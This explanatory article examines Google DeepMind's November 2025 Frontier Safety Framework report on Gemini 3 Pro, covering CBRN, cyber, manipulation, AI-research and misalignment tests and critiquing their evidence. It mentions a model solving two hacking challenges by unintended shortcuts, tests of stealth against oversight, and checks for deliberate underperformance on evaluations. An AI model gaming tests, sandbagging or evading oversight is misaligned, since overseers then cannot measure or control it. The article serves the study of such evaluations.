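# The Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report of November 2025

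## What is the Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework report?

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* is a 25-page account of how Google tested its AI model Gemini 3 Pro for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models, published it in November 2025, the month the model was released. The tests covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, manipulation of people, automation of AI research, and misalignment, which here means the risk that a model works against human control. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the capability levels at which its own rules call for heightened safeguards. The model did cross a lower threshold for cyberattacks, which is meant to warn that a model may be near such a level.

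### The report and the model card

*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model on 18 November 2025. The report was out by then. The Stack, a technology news site, linked to it in its launch story and recommended it as a corrective to the hype. The three executives mentioned the safety tests in their launch post but referred readers to the model card instead of the report.

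A model card is a short public description of a model, its limits and its safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long and mostly covers topics such as training data, hardware, benchmark scores and ordinary content safety. Its last page has the same five-row table of results as the report, but it doesn't describe the methods and links to the report for details.

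One sentence on these tests appears only in the card. It says that tests in Deep Think, an optional mode for harder problems, gave results consistent with the rest. Google was still holding Deep Think back for further safety testing at launch, so the sentence was probably added later.

Earlier Gemini models had no separate report of this kind. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, included a short table on "dangerous capabilities" in December 2023, before the framework existed. Google DeepMind published the framework results for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a section of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version of 9 May, and then as a section of the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The results for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. In the first version of the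 Gemini 2.5 Pro card, published on 16 April 2025, Google DeepMind had promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities. A week earlier, Fortune (2025) had pointed out that the model was available without a model card.

Google DeepMind has since relied on the report's results to assess a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, arguing in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.

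### Working back from harm to capability

The report follows the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published procedure for finding and handling capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented version 1 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind dates version 2 to 4 February 2025 and version 3 to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the Gemini 3 launch. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3 added manipulation to the list of risks and sharpened the definitions of the critical levels. Gemini 3 Pro was assessed under this version.

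The procedure starts with possible harms and works back to the model capabilities that could contribute to them. For each kind of risk, Google's staff first use threat modelling to work out how a model could contribute to a disaster: who would use it, for what, and at which step its help would matter. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind took at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per case then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates roughly show where a model could make a serious attack cheaper.

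The company had less evidence for other domains. AI research has no history of comparable harm, so the company set its levels there by overall judgement rather than a quantitative estimate. It tried to estimate harm for CBRN, but calls those estimates highly uncertain.

Google DeepMind uses the threat model to identify a critical capability level, or CCL. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines CCLs as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To find one, staff look at the main foreseeable paths to such harm and determine "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to lead to harm along those paths.

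The definitions for the CBRN and cyber domains depend on two terms, "uplift" and "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with working without generative AI. Expected harm is ordinarily probability times size, so if an attack would do harm *H*, and the model raises its probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the additional expected harm is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*. On that reading, a model could meet the definition by making a very large catastrophe slightly more likely or by making a smaller one easy to cause. Google doesn't say how many deaths or how much financial damage counts as "severe", so nobody outside the company can do this calculation.

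The word "minimal" is important because if every path to disaster requires a capability that the model lacks, the model cannot lead to disaster by any of those paths, and the developer need not first prove that its safeguards work. Google relies on this reasoning when it releases a model below the CCL. The reasoning covers only the paths that the threat modellers thought of, and it fails if the tests underestimate the model's capabilities.

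### Early warnings

Google does not test every version of every model, and capabilities grow between rounds of testing, so it tries to detect when a model is approaching a CCL well before the model reaches it. Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is. Each has an alert threshold set below the CCL, and a model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

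How low the mark must be depends on how often models are tested. In version 1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining model size, data, algorithms and computing power) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to use tests that any model would be expected to pass before coming that close to a CCL. Version 3 has no such figures. An assessment is due when a new frontier model is first made available to outside users, and again when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

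According to the May 2025 card, if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the CCL either. The company used Gemini 2.0 this way, as grounds for confidence about Gemini 2.5. A result below the alert threshold is therefore largely a forecast about the model's successors. The forecast depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly. If a model could jump from below the alert threshold to above the CCL between two rounds of tests, the buffer would provide no protection.

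### From test result to release

An assessment can have several outcomes. In the mildest, the model stays below the alert threshold, and no further assessment takes place until a new model or a material change requires one.

Meeting the alert threshold does not block the model's release, but Google then has to work out how far the model still is from the CCL, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response plan.

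The third outcome is the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which Google DeepMind gives a model when the evidence does not let it exclude that possibility. It then applies safeguards accordingly. When it decides whether a model may have reached a CCL, the company applies a safety margin to allow for the limits of its threat models and tests. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is not yet dangerous. But the company does not state how wide the margin is, and the label has no counterpart in the acceptance rules of framework version 3, which cover models that have reached a CCL and models that have not.

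Google had faced this situation in August 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind wrote then that it needed more evaluation to tell whether the model had reached the CBRN level. It went ahead with extra safeguards and an internal safety case. A safety case is a written argument, open to assessment, that the risks tied to a CCL have been reduced to an appropriate level. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, later analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

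Finally, Google may still release a model that reaches a CCL outright. For the misuse risks (CBRN, cyber and manipulation), the developers must build safeguards and a safety case, and a governance body within Google must judge the case adequate before outside users get the model. Google also considers whether it adequately protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. For the CCLs on AI research, the review must also come before any large-scale use inside Google.

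Google calls the conditions for going ahead its risk acceptance criteria. Under the criterion that mattered for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind deems a model's level of severe risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the assessment indicates that the model has reached no CCL. The company usually adds safeguards anyway, but the release does not depend on them under this rule.

To illustrate the order of the steps, suppose a developer's early warning evaluation consists of twenty hacking exercises, each testing one skill, with the alert threshold set at ten. Its threat modellers have concluded that a model would seriously help attackers only if it could carry an intrusion through several stages in a row.

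The new model solves seven exercises. That is below the alert threshold, so the developer may release it and will test again at the next big improvement.

Now suppose it solves fourteen. The alert goes off, but the count alone does not show whether the model has reached the CCL, because no exercise requires several stages in a row. Specialists therefore read the records of the attempts and test the model on some full-length attacks. If it fails all of them, they can conclude that it is below the CCL; release is acceptable, and the response plan starts. If it completes two, and the specialists cannot agree whether a real attacker would benefit, they cannot rule out that it has reached the CCL, and the developer has to add matching safeguards. If it completes nearly all of them, it has reached the CCL and needs an approved safety case before release. Gemini 3 Pro's cyber result matched the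 first case, in which the alert goes off but the model fails every full-length attack.

### The results for Gemini 3 Pro

The table restates the report's five rows of results in plain words and adds the status of each alert threshold. The report lists the CCL as "not reached" in every row. In the last row, "situational awareness" means a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting it runs in, and "stealth" means its ability to get around basic oversight.

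| Domain | What the critical level would mean | What the tests showed | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enough uplift for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to help such people significantly | Not met |
| Cybersecurity | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 11 of 12 hard single-skill tasks solved; none of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks solved from start to finish | Met |
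| Harmful manipulation | Power to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | More effect on people than material without generative AI, but no significant gain over earlier models | Not met |
| Machine learning R&D | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Better than Gemini 2.5, especially on two engineering tasks, but an overall score substantially below the alert | Not met |
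| Misalignment (exploratory) | Enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | None reported |

Gemini 3 Pro met only one alert threshold, the one for cyberattacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had also met. It did not meet the CBRN threshold under version 3 of the framework. Deep Think had met that threshold under version 2, before Google changed the definitions. Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place for both domains and describes those for CBRN as a precaution.

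The rows also cover different versions of the model. For cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, Google reports results from the final version of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran the full CBRN suite and the misalignment tests on what it calls a similar earlier version, and the outside testers also used an earlier version. Google's general capability tests showed no material change between the two versions, and it ran some limited extra CBRN checks on the final one. Relying on the earlier results is sensible if the general tests would detect a change in, say, stealth, but the report gives no evidence on whether they would.

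Based on these results, Google judged the model acceptable for deployment and approved the launch through its internal decision-making process. Four of the five domains have explicit acceptance criteria, including harmful manipulation, although Google describes that domain's CCL as exploratory too.

Misalignment is the exception, because framework version 3 sets no acceptance criteria for it. Research on how to test for this risk is at an early stage, so Google DeepMind describes its two misalignment levels, Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2, as illustrative. The company regards its CCLs on AI research as the more mature way to manage the same danger. "CCL not reached" in the last row is therefore only a test result, and the framework had no rule on whether Google could still have released Gemini 3 Pro if it had reached Level 1.

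## Does Gemini 3 Pro help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons?

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro could save would-be weapon makers some time but would not help them enough to cause severe additional harm. Its evidence came mostly from written tests and from experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The company also considered early results from an experiment in which beginners did real laboratory work, half of them with access to AI models.

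### What the critical level requires

Google DeepMind's critical level in this domain is CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if the help it gives "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios" adds severe expected harm.

"Low to medium resourced actors" presumably excludes governments with weapons programmes, which can hire their own scientists. Google doesn't specify a budget, team size or level of training for the actors it includes, so it is unclear whether they include a trained biologist working alone, who has few resources but plenty of skill. The verdict depends partly on this, because outside testers found the model more useful to people with training than to people without.

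The reference scenarios are specific routes to an attack. Google's staff drew them from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, and looked for cases in which Gemini 3 Pro could plausibly give meaningful help. They used rough estimates of harm mainly to prioritise scenarios. Google keeps the scenarios private. Its verdict covers only the scenarios' "key stages", so a model could help a good deal with a minor step and still pass.

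Google's experts look at all the evidence together and decide whether they can rule out severe added harm, the last part of the definition. They have no formula for deciding this from the test results.

### Written tests

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Google treats a low score as indirect evidence that a model is less likely to help someone cause harm, because the questions cover knowledge needed to make a weapon. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could help, because making a weapon takes more than that knowledge.

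Gemini 3 Pro's scores gave little of this reassurance. It did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, which has questions on practical biology research, with a notable gain over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the DNA cloning questions. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, did not change significantly.

An unchanged score is reassuring only if the earlier score was low, and the best AI models were already strong in this area. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Google seems to have given the multiple-choice results little weight, since it left them out when it summed up the evidence for its verdict.

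Google also asked open-ended questions, some with a fixed series of follow-ups, about different kinds of attacker, equipment and intended harm. Reviewers looked for signs that the answers would help an attacker. They found the science generally accurate, but the answers added little to what is already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that people with modest resources would need to act. Most of the help was saved time. Because Google fixed the follow-ups in advance, these questions could not show what help a persistent user would get by coming back with a particular problem.

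### Experts against the web

Red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, comes closer to that situation. Google's experts worked through detailed scenarios in stages. For each stage, they had a short summary of what a person could find using only the internet, and tried to get something better from the model.

The experts judged the uplift minimal in all four domains. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved time by gathering public information, and its answers lacked actionable detail or correct sequences of steps. The experts found the nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but hardly new. The finding of minimal nuclear uplift therefore depends on the information already being public. Obtaining nuclear material is another obstacle, but Google does not mention it in its published reasoning.

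The web summaries could bias this comparison in either direction. An expert who treats a fact as available online assumes that the attacker would find, recognise and trust it. A beginner might not, so the comparison could make the model look less helpful than it is. A short summary may also omit facts that a patient searcher would find, which would make the model look more helpful than it is.

Google also brought in unnamed outside testers, who ran their own red-teaming exercise for chemical and biological risks. They found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for people with less training. A plausible reason for the negative cases is that an incomplete answer can mislead a beginner who, unlike an expert, would not spot the gap.

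For radiological and nuclear risks, the outside testers rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second level on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. They still judged its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to give significant uplift. Google describes this as consistent with its own findings, which is a generous reading, because Google's experts found minimal uplift and yet called the nuclear answers generally actionable. The two groups may have used these words differently, but Google does not explain how either group scored the model.

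### Beginners in a laboratory

All of these tests assess only text. A person making a biological weapon also has to handle cells, liquids and equipment, and much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Google acknowledges this problem, calling model evaluations "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

For this reason, Google also looked at preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, coordinated and partly funded the trial. It compared novices who could use AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google called the results "a useful signal" but published no figures.

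Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the figures in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports what is almost certainly the same trial. They worked at Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders, and the comparison and the Gemini models also match Google's description.

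Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions. They used the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' abilities rather than the companies' safeguards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

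The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was not significant.

The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong answers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

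So few people finished that the main comparison can't rule out either a large drop in success or a rise to more than double. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

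After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models probably helped a little, and a large effect is unlikely.

Experts had expected AI to help more. Before the trial, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rate was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The smaller effect found in the trial supports Google's view that a model can do very well on written questions and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory.

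The trial is less informative about Gemini 3 Pro because the participants used its predecessors. They were also all novices, whereas Google's outside testers saw the benefit mainly among trained users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models and more practised users could do better. In other ways, success was easier in the trial than it would be in real life, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

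### From missing detail to no severe uplift

Google argues that Gemini 3 Pro's answers lack novelty and detail, so people with modest resources could not do much more with them than with a search engine. It concludes that the model does not add severe expected harm.

The lack of novelty only weakly supports this conclusion. In the trial, the clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, a routine technique that textbooks cover. If that gain was real, it came from information that was already public but new to the participants. Beginners usually struggle to find the right instructions, put them in order and work out what went wrong, and a model can help with all of this without adding anything to public knowledge.

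The lack of detail is much better support. Making a weapon takes a series of steps, and failing at one can end the attempt. The trial is consistent with this, since the AI group was ahead at nearly every step, but no more of its members completed the whole core sequence than of the other group's. If a model makes the easy steps easier but not the hardest one, most attackers will still fail.

Saved time is harder to assess because it makes little difference to someone who would have succeeded anyway but could matter a lot to someone who would otherwise have given up. Google judged the time savings too small to add severe harm and published no measurement of them.

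Even a small effect might matter under Google's own definition. The pooled model of Hong and colleagues gave an estimated increase in success on the core tasks by a factor of 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would give about 8.7%, or roughly two more successes in every hundred attempts. Whether this amounts to severe expected harm depends on how many people try, how much harder it is to make a real weapon than to complete these exercises, and how many people the weapon would kill. The trial cannot settle these questions. A statistically insignificant result can still be compatible with an increase in risk that a government would care about.

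Google also changed the question slightly between its method and its conclusion. The experts were supposed to decide whether they could rule out severe added harm, but Google wrote in the summary that the results "do not show evidence" of such uplift. The two are equivalent only if the tests would probably have detected the uplift had it existed, which is doubtful, at least for the trial.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, report that another developer, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Claude Opus 4 was among the models available in the wet-lab trial. Anthropic's threshold differs from Google's, so the two decisions do not contradict each other. But they show how much such decisions depend on the amount of doubt a company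 will accept when ruling out a risk.

In *Gemini 3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Google is relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge. He thought this might be effective protection for now, and he did not think Gemini 3 posed a severe risk of this kind. But he objected that "they don't have a good plan to notice" when the model begins to gain that knowledge. Google assumes that the change will be gradual and will show up on its tests, and Mowshowitz doubted both assumptions. He also criticised the company for citing the wet-lab trial without giving its results.

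Google has some ways to notice when a model starts to give real help. The virology test covers practical troubleshooting that people normally learn by working in a laboratory, and red-teamers can ask a model to help with a procedure that has gone wrong. But models had already beaten experts on such written questions before the trial began, and they then gave the novices in the laboratory only modest help. If high scores did not predict real help in 2025, even higher scores would not show when models had begun to provide it.

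Laboratory trials measure the right thing, and Google says it is investing in them, but they are slow. The Active Site trial began in June 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro became available. Although it was the largest trial of its kind, it would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Mowshowitz was right on this point. The evidence in the report makes it plausible that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, but gives much less reason to think that Google would promptly notice if a later model crossed it.

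### Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026 Google still considered its models to be below the threshold, according to Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

The assessment was different three months later, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on the newer model on 13 October. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the critical level for biology. It had also been unable at first to rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level.

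This does not show that the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, eleven months earlier, was wrong. Google's process did detect a change, which partly answers Mowshowitz. But it may have detected the change too late, because a model's real usefulness in a laboratory could have grown before the tests led Google to change its verdict.

Google also examined the domain more closely than it had a year earlier. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up about twelve pages, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It includes a separate assessment against a tracked capability level, a tier that Google DeepMind added to the framework in April 2026, below the critical level. It also covers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which Google had not discussed in the CBRN results for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the company could no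 longer rely on a lack of capability alone, its safeguards now mattered much more. Google DeepMind separately tested how well the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse held up when people tried to get around them.

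## How close did Gemini 3 Pro come to the critical level for cyberattacks?

Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyberattacks because it solved almost all of Google's hard single-skill exercises. Google placed the model below the critical level because it completed none of the simulated attacks. That verdict is plausible, but the model's distance from the critical level is harder to judge because Google published much less about the simulated attacks than about the exercises.

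### What an attack costs

The critical level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, depends on how much a model helps with high-impact attacks. Google measures this help mainly by how much cheaper an attack would become if the attacker had the model. It had reworded the level's definition two months before Gemini 3 Pro's launch.

The reasoning comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), which argues that advanced attacks have been rare partly because they are expensive. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take experts months. If AI did some of this work, more people could afford such attacks, and groups that already carry them out could attack more targets.

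To find out which phases cost the most, the researchers selected 13 attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet worm, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax data breach. Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase of these attacks without AI, plus expenses such as hardware. The researchers then converted the days to dollars, using a salary of $500,000.

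Weaponization, in which the attacker prepares the malicious software, was the most expensive phase, at 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance made up 19%, and the last phase, in which the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, made up 18%.

These shares limit how much an attacker can save with a model that is good at only one phase. If AI did all the weaponization for free, the average attack would still cost 64% of the original amount. If it also did the reconnaissance, the attack would cost 45%. To cut the cost of an attack to a tenth, AI would have to take over 90% of the work by cost, which means nearly every phase.

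This is a good reason to test complete attacks as well as single skills. But Google doesn't say how large a saving would put a model at the critical level. If halving the cost were enough, a model could reach that level without being able to run an attack by itself.

The estimates also describe a Google security expert, who could do every phase given enough time. An amateur may be unable to do some phases at all. A model that supplies the one missing skill could help an amateur much more than that skill's share of the cost suggests.

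### Fifty exercises and thirteen simulated attacks

Google DeepMind identified four skill areas that such attacks require. Reconnaissance is finding and using information about a target. Tool development is writing software for attacks, and tool usage is using existing software. Operational security is staying hidden during and after the attack.

Google tests these skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Rodriguez and colleagues took the 50 challenges in the first set from the private library of an outside company, Pattern Labs. This made it less likely that models had seen the answers in training. Each challenge covers a single task that tends to slow attackers down, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Twelve are "hard", meaning that even experienced practitioners find them difficult.

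The second challenge set consists of 13 simulated attacks, in which the model must complete several stages in a row to reach the flag. It might have to scout the target, break in, map the network and then break into another machine. The set covers all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues considered most important, including phishing, malware and denial of service. Google commissioned this set because it expected the first one to become too easy for models.

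Gemini 3 Pro worked on the challenges as an agent, meaning it could run commands and scripts, search the web and revise its plan as it went. Google's security experts then reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached the critical level.

### Eleven out of twelve

The scores on the 12 hard challenges rose quickly. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues found that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash could solve one. The model often got command syntax wrong or got stuck trying small variations of an idea that didn't work. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

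Some of the last increase may be due to better tools. Only Gemini 3 Pro had web search, a tool for reading long files and the ability to run Python on Windows machines. Google DeepMind also let it take more than 40 steps per attempt, the limit for the other models, but doesn't say how many more. Google warns that these differences prevent a strict comparison. It reports no test of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model itself.

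This choice was sensible because Google wanted to know what its newest model could do, and older models were further from the critical level. Real attackers can also search the web, so the score of 11 is a better guide to the danger than a score without web search would have been, though it is a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

In two of the 11 solved challenges, Gemini 3 Pro reached the flag by a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records of these attempts and judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier. They thought the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google counted them as a precaution.

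Mowshowitz found the shortcuts more troubling than Google did, because the model had in effect hacked two of the hacking tests. He also thought Google had confirmed that the model could solve those challenges without the shortcuts. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the experts inferred it from the records and Google does not mention fixing the challenges and rerunning them. But he had a point about the shortcuts. Attackers look for unplanned ways in, so a model that finds one is showing a relevant skill, and Google was right to count the two challenges.

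The higher score did not trigger a new alert because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met the alert threshold, which Google has not published. The hard challenges can measure almost no further progress, since only one remains unsolved. Google had already dropped its other cyber tests, saying they added little to this benchmark.

Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and well-defined uses of tools. The model did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google considered this consistent with its own results.

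The finding about speed deserves more attention than Google gave it. In Google's threat model, the danger comes from lower costs, and most of the cost of an attack is skilled labour. A model that does routine work faster than a person reduces that cost even if it fails at the hard parts, but Google's score does not measure speed.

### One success is enough

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of its attempts. If the chance of success in each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the challenge in *N* attempts is

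1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The result depends heavily on *N*, the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success in each attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, of solving the challenge in 10 attempts. The probability rises to 53% with 75 attempts and 63% with 100.

Google gave different models different numbers of attempts. The table shows each model's chance of getting credit for a challenge at two per-attempt success rates.

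| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of solving it at 1% per attempt | Chance of solving it at 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10–30 | 10–26% | 40–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 39% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Google DeepMind lists "increased attempt budgets" among the advantages that Gemini 3 Pro had over earlier generations. By its own figures, this is true only compared with the 2.0 models and Deep Think. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a third more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro but solved fewer hard challenges, so the number of attempts can't explain the improvement over 2.5 Pro, though the tools and the longer attempts might.

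Under this rule, a model can also score high without being reliable. If Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded in only 3.3% of its attempts at each hard challenge, it would still have solved 11 of the 12 on average. Its real success rates may have been much higher, but Google did not publish them.

A model that usually fails can still help an attacker who is writing malicious software on their own computer. The attacker can let it fail thirty times and use the one version that works, paying only for computing time, which may cost far less than several days of an expert's work. Such a model is much less useful against a live target, where every failed attempt could alert the defenders.

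For this reason, Google's rule is a good choice for an early warning, since it catches rare successes. It is less suitable for estimating how much cheaper an attack becomes, because that also requires the success rate and the price of each attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measuring success rates, the time a task takes and how easily the model can repeat it on other targets, and combining such measures into a score for the cost reduction. Google published no such score for Gemini 3 Pro.

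### None out of thirteen

The simulated attacks decided the verdict. Google calls the results preliminary, but says they "confirm" that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level.

A score of zero is more informative under Google's rule than under a stricter one, because a single lucky attempt would have been enough to avoid it. But it does not show that the model had no chance of success. If a model fails all 75 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate at 95% confidence is about 4%, found by solving (1 − *p*)^75 = 0.05 for *p*. With 10 failures the limit would be 26%, and with 200 it would be 1.5%.

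Google doesn't say how many attempts it made at each simulated attack. It gives a general figure of 75 for Gemini 3 Pro, and a range of 10 to 200 across all models and challenges. If the model had 75 attempts at each of the 13 attacks, it failed all 975. If the attacks were also equally hard, its success rate was probably below 0.3%. But they presumably varied in difficulty, so the 4% limit is the safer figure for the easiest one.

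A model with a success rate below 0.3% could still have a good deal of ability. If an attack has four stages and a model gets through each one 23% of the time, it will complete all four in only about 0.3% of attempts. A person working with the same model would do much better, since they could do the stage where it got stuck or let it retry that stage without starting over.

The main weakness in the argument from the zero score is that the critical level is about the help a model gives to people, while the simulated attacks measure what it can do alone. Google wrote that AI would make attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills. A model that completes three stages out of four has automated a large part of the work but still scores zero. Google did not report how far Gemini 3 Pro got in any of the 13 attacks.

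Google's experts had the full results, including any partial successes, and still judged the model to be below the level. The cost estimates also suggest that a major attack would remain expensive even if the model helped with a few phases. And a single-skill challenge leaves out a difficult part of an attack, working out what to do next when nobody has set the task. These points make it reasonable to think that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the level, but Google did not publish enough for outsiders to check this.

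Mowshowitz made a similar complaint. In his summary, the model passed the old test, and Google then declared it safe because it failed a new one "which we aren't showing you at all". He thought Gemini 3 probably did give attackers substantial help, partly because of Anthropic's recent reports on cyberattacks, and that Google was playing this down.

Google's report addresses this complaint only by saying that Google hopes to publish more details of the second challenge set in future. Google has a legitimate reason to keep the challenges themselves secret, because a model could learn the answers if they were public. But that doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the number of stages the model completed or the time a human expert would need, since none of these would reveal the answers.

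Mowshowitz's stronger claim, that the model gave substantial uplift, is compatible with Google's verdict, because a model could help many ordinary criminals without adding harm at the scale Google calls severe. His evidence is also indirect, since he relies on Anthropic's reports about its own models. The outside testers' findings are better evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could save attackers time, but they don't show how much harm that would cause.

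### Later Gemini models

Google tested the next version three months later. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again met the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. The card does not give the number of challenges the model solved, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more details of the tests.

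According to the card, the model performed considerably worse in Deep Think mode than in the ordinary mode once Google took the cost of running it into account. Even with a large amount of computing power, it did not seem more capable. The threat model calls for this sort of comparison, and Google had not published one for Gemini 3 Pro.

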